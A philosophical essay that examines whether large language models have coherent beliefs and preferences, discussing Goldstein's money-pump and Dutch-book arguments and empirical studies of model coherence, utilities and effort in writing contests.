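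Hurley discusses experiments by Sarah Boysen in which a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. The experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee, and the first got the other dish. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount, and so got the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which the chimpanzees had already learned, they pointed to the smaller number and got more sweets. They may have been able to act on their reason for choosing the smaller amount only when symbols replaced the sweets. Other reasons might be usable only in social life. For example, a monkey might infer from two monkeys' fights with a third that one outranks the other, but be unable to make the same kind of inference about food.

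Stich holds that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new conclusions. Hurley denies that acting for reasons requires this much, but she requires some flexibility within an island. The animal must be able to pursue the same goal by different means and use the same means for different goals. It must also be able to make mistakes.

Davidson would doubt that an animal could have a thought about smaller amounts if it could use the thought in only one task. A reasonable reply is that an animal that is coherent only within one task may have only a narrower thought. A chimpanzee that succeeded only with numerals might believe that pointing to "2" gets it more sweets than pointing to "6", without having any general belief about smaller amounts.

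Hurley's demand for flexibility also limits how small an island can be. Suppose a frog could get food only by flicking its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and did so whether or not it was hungry. By Hurley's standard, the frog would not be acting for a reason, because it would have no other way to pursue a fly and no other use for its tongue. This would be true even though we could describe each flick as rational, given a desire for flies and a belief that one was in front of it.

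## Do language models meet the requirement?

A large language model can respond in far more ways than a frog, but its responses may not fit together. Goldstein argues that the way these models produce text keeps them from being fully coherent. A model calculates how likely each word is to come next. After "long explanations of AI are", in his example, it might give "dull" a probability of 0.4, and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. The system then either picks the most likely word, which is called greedy selection, or picks one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that word to the text and repeats the process.

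### Cycles and sure losses

Suppose we ask a model to choose between two of three actions, A, B and C, and start a new conversation for each pair. Goldstein imagines that the probabilities of its answers reflect four possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
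| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

Every ranking is transitive, but a greedy model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so a money pump would work on it. In effect, it takes a majority vote among the rankings, as the three judges did. (Goldstein's text puts the weight of the rankings with A above B at 0.8, but his table gives 0.6.)

A model that draws its answers at random produces a cycle only some of the time. With these figures, the chance of a cycle is 0.6³ = 0.216 in one direction and 0.4³ = 0.064 in the other, or 28% in total, compared with 25% for coin tosses. Such a model can give some probability to two different rankings without being open to a money pump, contrary to what Goldstein says. If the only two rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, the model always chooses A over B and C, so no combination of its answers forms a cycle.

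His Dutch book works in a similar way. A and B are two claims that cannot both be true, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Probability of hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If we ask about A and B separately, a greedy model follows the first hypothesis and answers 30% and 40%. If we ask about "A or B", it answers 30%, because the other two hypotheses both give 30% and together have a probability of 0.6. Suppose the model uses these answers as prices for bets that each pay $100. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If A or B is true, it wins $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither is true, no bet pays, so it loses $40 either way.

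A person who was unsure which hypothesis was right could avoid this by averaging. Her credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The same method would give her a credence of 25% in B and 46% in "A or B", which is the sum of her credences in A and B. The greedy model goes wrong because it gives the most likely answer instead of averaging over all the answers.

Goldstein makes two assumptions about the model's probabilities. The first is that they are semantically coherent: the probability of an answer depends on what the question and answer mean. Some real models have violated this. After training on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", a model might be unable to say who the first woman in space was. The second assumption is that the model is uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. In the Dutch book, for example, the most likely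 hypothesis has a probability below 0.5. His conclusion depends on these assumptions, and a model that was certain of one ranking would have no cycles.

### Would people do any better?

Goldstein thinks people's incoherence is different, because we can explain it as noise or bias that interferes with their pursuit of what they want. He does not compare his table with the experiments on human transitivity, but the comparison weakens this contrast. A language model that draws its answers at random from his table chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time. These choices satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) to be no more than 1, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. They must satisfy it, because they come from a mixture of transitive rankings, as choices do in Regenwetter and colleagues' model. If one of Tversky's students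 had chosen in these proportions, Regenwetter and colleagues would have counted the student's preferences as transitive but variable.

A greedy model with the same table fails, since 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Users can often move a model closer to greedy selection by lowering a setting called the temperature. It would be strange if a model lost its desires when someone turned down the temperature, so having desires can't depend on passing this test.

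Passing doesn't show that a model has preferences either, since someone who chooses by tossing a coin also passes. The academic kept the same ranking all day, which is some reason to attribute preferences to them. We have no similar reason in the case of a model that uses a new ranking for each question, if the ranking affects nothing else.

### One agent per conversation

Within a single conversation, a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones because they are part of the text it continues. If a capable model has assigned 30% to A and 40% to B, it will assign 70% to "A or B". Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't rule out coherence here. He suggests that each conversation might have its own agent, even if the underlying model is not an agent.

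In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Researchers can use these terms to describe a model's behaviour without choosing a theory of belief, so the terms don't settle whether the model has beliefs.

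Conversations are better candidates for separate agents than many of the fragments that philosophers have proposed for human minds. We can tell where a conversation begins and ends without looking for a contradiction, and a conversation can last long enough to guide many answers. But some conversations contain only one question. An agent that existed for a single answer could hardly be incoherent, and attributing beliefs to it would not help us predict anything beyond that answer.

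A different problem in longer conversations is that a model may be consistent only because it fits its new answers to its earlier ones. Goldstein compares the model to a "resolute" chooser, who sticks to her earlier choices even when her preferences now favour something else. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Having chosen A over B and B over C, she resolves to take A over C, although she would still rather have C. Her choices look transitive even though her preferences are not. To find out whether a model that says A is better than C has come to prefer A, we would have to ask questions that its earlier answers don't settle, such as how to spend a budget that could help bring about either A or C.

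### Beliefs behind the answers

Another reply is that a model has coherent beliefs that its answers fail to express. In 2024, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues proposed measuring a model's credence in a claim by adding up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and other ways of agreeing, then dividing by the total probability of agreeing and disagreeing. A greedy model could then resemble the voter who gave each of two candidates a 0.4 chance of winning, in that both have coherent credences but give contradictory yes-or-no answers. Other researchers, including Herrmann and Levinstein, look for beliefs in the model's internal computations.

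Goldstein replies that these states don't cause behaviour in the way beliefs do. A person's beliefs combine with her desires to make some actions more attractive than others, whereas a model outputs a word because the word is likely. Likelihood can't stand in for attractiveness, because the two combine differently. The probability of getting either a pen or a bicycle, but not both, is the sum of the two probabilities, while the value of that prospect lies between the values of the pen and the bicycle.

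This shows that the last step in producing a word involves only probabilities. But the last step before a person speaks is a set of muscle movements, which don't involve desires either. The question is whether something like belief and desire helps determine the probabilities at an earlier step. Goldstein grants that this is possible in principle, but objects that the resulting answers would still be too incoherent.

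One of his own examples makes this objection less convincing. He imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its word probabilities. The bets she accepted would be incoherent, but she might choose them so that their first letters spelled "help". She has beliefs and desires, and her message is good evidence of them. So there could be a believer inside a machine that makes incoherent bets, but we would need some other orderly behaviour, such as the message, to have reason to think there was one.

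### Can training reduce the incoherence?

The third reply is that a model's probabilities could differ from those in Goldstein's tables. For example, a model could give up semantic coherence and assign "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B" after answering "no" about A and "no" about B. Goldstein objects that this would make the model worse at predicting text, because many of the people who wrote the text accepted A, many others accepted B, and all of them would accept "A or B".

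Alternatively, the model could be certain about likelihoods and give all its probability to a single answer, such as the 21% that a person would reach by averaging. Goldstein thinks training prevents this. A model's training texts contain many answers, so it predicts best by spreading its probability among them, and developers often add a penalty for extreme predictions.

This is a good point about models trained only to predict text. But developers also train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, which changes the probabilities and need not preserve the variety in the original texts. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model could calculate the average there and then be almost certain that the answer is 21%.

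Some evidence suggests that reasoning and training make language models more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) describes an experiment in which language models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory but followed them much better when they reasoned more. It also describes a study in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made the forecasts more consistent with one another, although the researchers had not aimed for this.

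In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much incoherence remains. They showed 15 models the previous 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The last figure exceeds the sum of the first two by 0.0334. A bettor who splits a dollar of stakes equally among three bets is guaranteed a third of that, or about 1.1 cents.

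The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average guaranteed loss of about 0.2 cents per dollar, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, about 20 cents. On the same measure, Goldstein's imagined model loses $40 on total stakes of $300, or about 13 cents per dollar. All 15 models produce answers by predicting words, yet their incoherence differed by a factor of nearly 100. So even if Goldstein is right that word prediction makes some incoherence inevitable, the amount can be very small. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

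On some tests, models are more coherent than people. Andrews reports that when researchers asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in each of four areas, better than people's scores in similar experiments. But he notes that the researchers used fairly few budgets, and that more varied ones might have revealed more contradictions.

Researchers have also tested whether models act on the probabilities they report. In simplified medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions did not fully match their reported probabilities, though the mismatch was small for the strongest models.

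### The same question in other words

A model's coherence can depend heavily on how we ask it questions. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, adding irrelevant details to the questions could make its answers about ten times more incoherent. Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline had a larger effect. Even a sensible instruction to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers less coherent, but giving the model those frequencies helped.

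People are sensitive to wording too, as the experiments about Linda showed. But we usually have some idea why a wording affects them, and can often predict its effect. If irrelevant details changed a model's answers in ways nobody could predict, the beliefs we attributed to it after one question would be little help in predicting its answer to the next.

For Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the central issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They think that models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of rich planning that beliefs and desires make possible, but that the evidence is not decisive. Games are a useful test because a player has to keep pursuing the same goal as the situation changes.

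Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role. This is reasonable, since we don't expect an actor's lines in one play to be consistent with his lines in another. A good score is then evidence about the forecaster the model is playing, and we would need further evidence to attribute the same beliefs to the model in other roles.

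### Kayaks, asteroids and ladders

The best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes. One was "You receive a kayak", and another described an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, repeating the question with the options in both orders. They used the answers to estimate an average utility for each outcome and how much that utility varied.

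Larger models had clearer preferences and fewer cycles. When Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. The rate for Rose's students was just under 2%, but they were comparing crimes of similar seriousness, which is harder to do consistently than comparing a kayak, $500,000 and an asteroid.

Combining a model's answers from the two orders also hides one kind of disorder. A model that always picked the first option would pick each outcome half the time and seem indifferent between them all. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this bias from indifference by looking at the probabilities behind each answer. A model that is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option should give each option a probability of one half in both orders.

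Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested some of the same outcomes more severely. They turned each of 100 outcomes into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. For instance, a ladder about press freedom might start with a country closing most of its newspapers and end with it abolishing censorship. A model compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers the original version to another outcome, and a better version to the original, it should also prefer the better version to that outcome. Otherwise, its preferences form a cycle.

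When models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one with an average accuracy of 97.3%. The rate at which a model chose an outcome over a different one should never have fallen as the first outcome improved, but on average this held in only 59.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80.1%. Larger models were not always more coherent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by between 17 and 33 percentage points, but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

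These figures make the models look less coherent than they are, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of going the right way, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps went the right way. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would also pass every time, because its line would be flat. Opus 4.6's lines were unusually flat, so its high score may be partly due to ignoring the changes.

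Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually made the same choice nearly every time, even when their choices conflicted. Goldstein's explanation, which relies on uncertainty, could still apply, because the researchers set the temperature to 0. That setting makes a model choose its most likely answer almost every time, so a model that gave one option a probability of 0.6 would look as decisive as one that gave it 0.99. The conflicting choices could therefore come from the kind of majority vote in Goldstein's table.

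The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements among the people whose writing they learned from. If so, a model might resemble a library, which has no beliefs of its own even though its books contradict one another. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the more general idea that models are tools for passing on what people have written, like printing presses.

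### Essays for giant pandas

Someone who wants to save giant pandas will usually make an effort to save them, not just say that she prefers it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that tested whether models' preferences also affect their effort. The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and found coherent preferences in all of them. The models then competed at writing tasks, such as essays, grant abstracts and translations. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models judged the entries.

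No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the prize was an outcome it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake. The models were able to write better, since their writing improved when the researchers told them to try as hard as possible. With that instruction, 88.1% of the 59 features the researchers measured, such as length and vocabulary, changed in the direction the judges favoured. When the prize was a preferred outcome, 52.5% did, about what we would expect by chance.

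A commenter objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that models wrote worse when the prize was something very harmful, such as research into biological weapons that target ethnic groups. If the models had ignored the prizes as fictional, the type of prize should have made no difference. The models also rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning.

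The reply is good, but it shows that prizes sometimes affect what models do. We would expect someone who doesn't want a weapon to exist to write a worse essay to avoid funding it. The researchers presume that the models learned in training to avoid helping with harmful projects, though many human aversions come from training too. The results therefore count against treating the models' rankings of pandas and policies as desires, but they leave open whether the models have other desires, including a desire to follow instructions. The researchers didn't test people, so we don't know how much better people would write for a prize that goes to a stranger's charity.

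### What each theory implies

An interpretationist should assess different attributions separately. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues calculated predict how models answer questions about which outcome they prefer. If they were utilities in the ordinary sense, they should also have predicted how well the models wrote, but they didn't. This is like finding that Nadia doesn't follow the cheap dish when the canteen moves it to the right. Beliefs and desires might still explain what a model does in a long game or conversation better than other short descriptions would. Word probabilities predict the model's every move, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, just as a complete account of Nadia's brain wouldn't show that she had no desires.

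Some philosophers see such results as a problem for interpretationism itself. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too readily. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) recommends borrowing methods from social scientists who study unfamiliar cultures, to decide when strange behaviour is irrational and needs a different kind of explanation.

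Stalnaker and Marcus require dispositions to act, and the essay experiment suggests that models lack them for many of the outcomes they say they prefer. Schwitzgebel would also consider inference and feeling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model would be at best in between having and lacking this preference, much as Geraldine is in between about Adam. If it has no conscious experiences, it fits the stereotype for the preference even less well.

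Goldstein suggests that a system that makes errors at the human rate might be coherent enough to have beliefs and desires. Language models have mixed results by this standard. GPT-3.5 divided its budgets more consistently than people do, but GPT-OSS-120B is sensitive to irrelevant details in a way that may be unlike any familiar human weakness.

For a representationalist, inconsistent answers are only indirect evidence about what is inside a model. But if a model thinks by association alone, as Gottlieb and colleagues suggest it might, Fodor would probably deny that its thoughts are beliefs, since they would not reliably lead to the right conclusions.

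Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its internal computations, more accurately for larger models. But predicting choices from an inner state doesn't show that the state causes them. Researchers could test this by altering the state that seems to record how much a model values giant pandas. If this changed the model's answers to questions about pandas but not its essays, the state would help it answer such questions, but it would not be a desire to save pandas.
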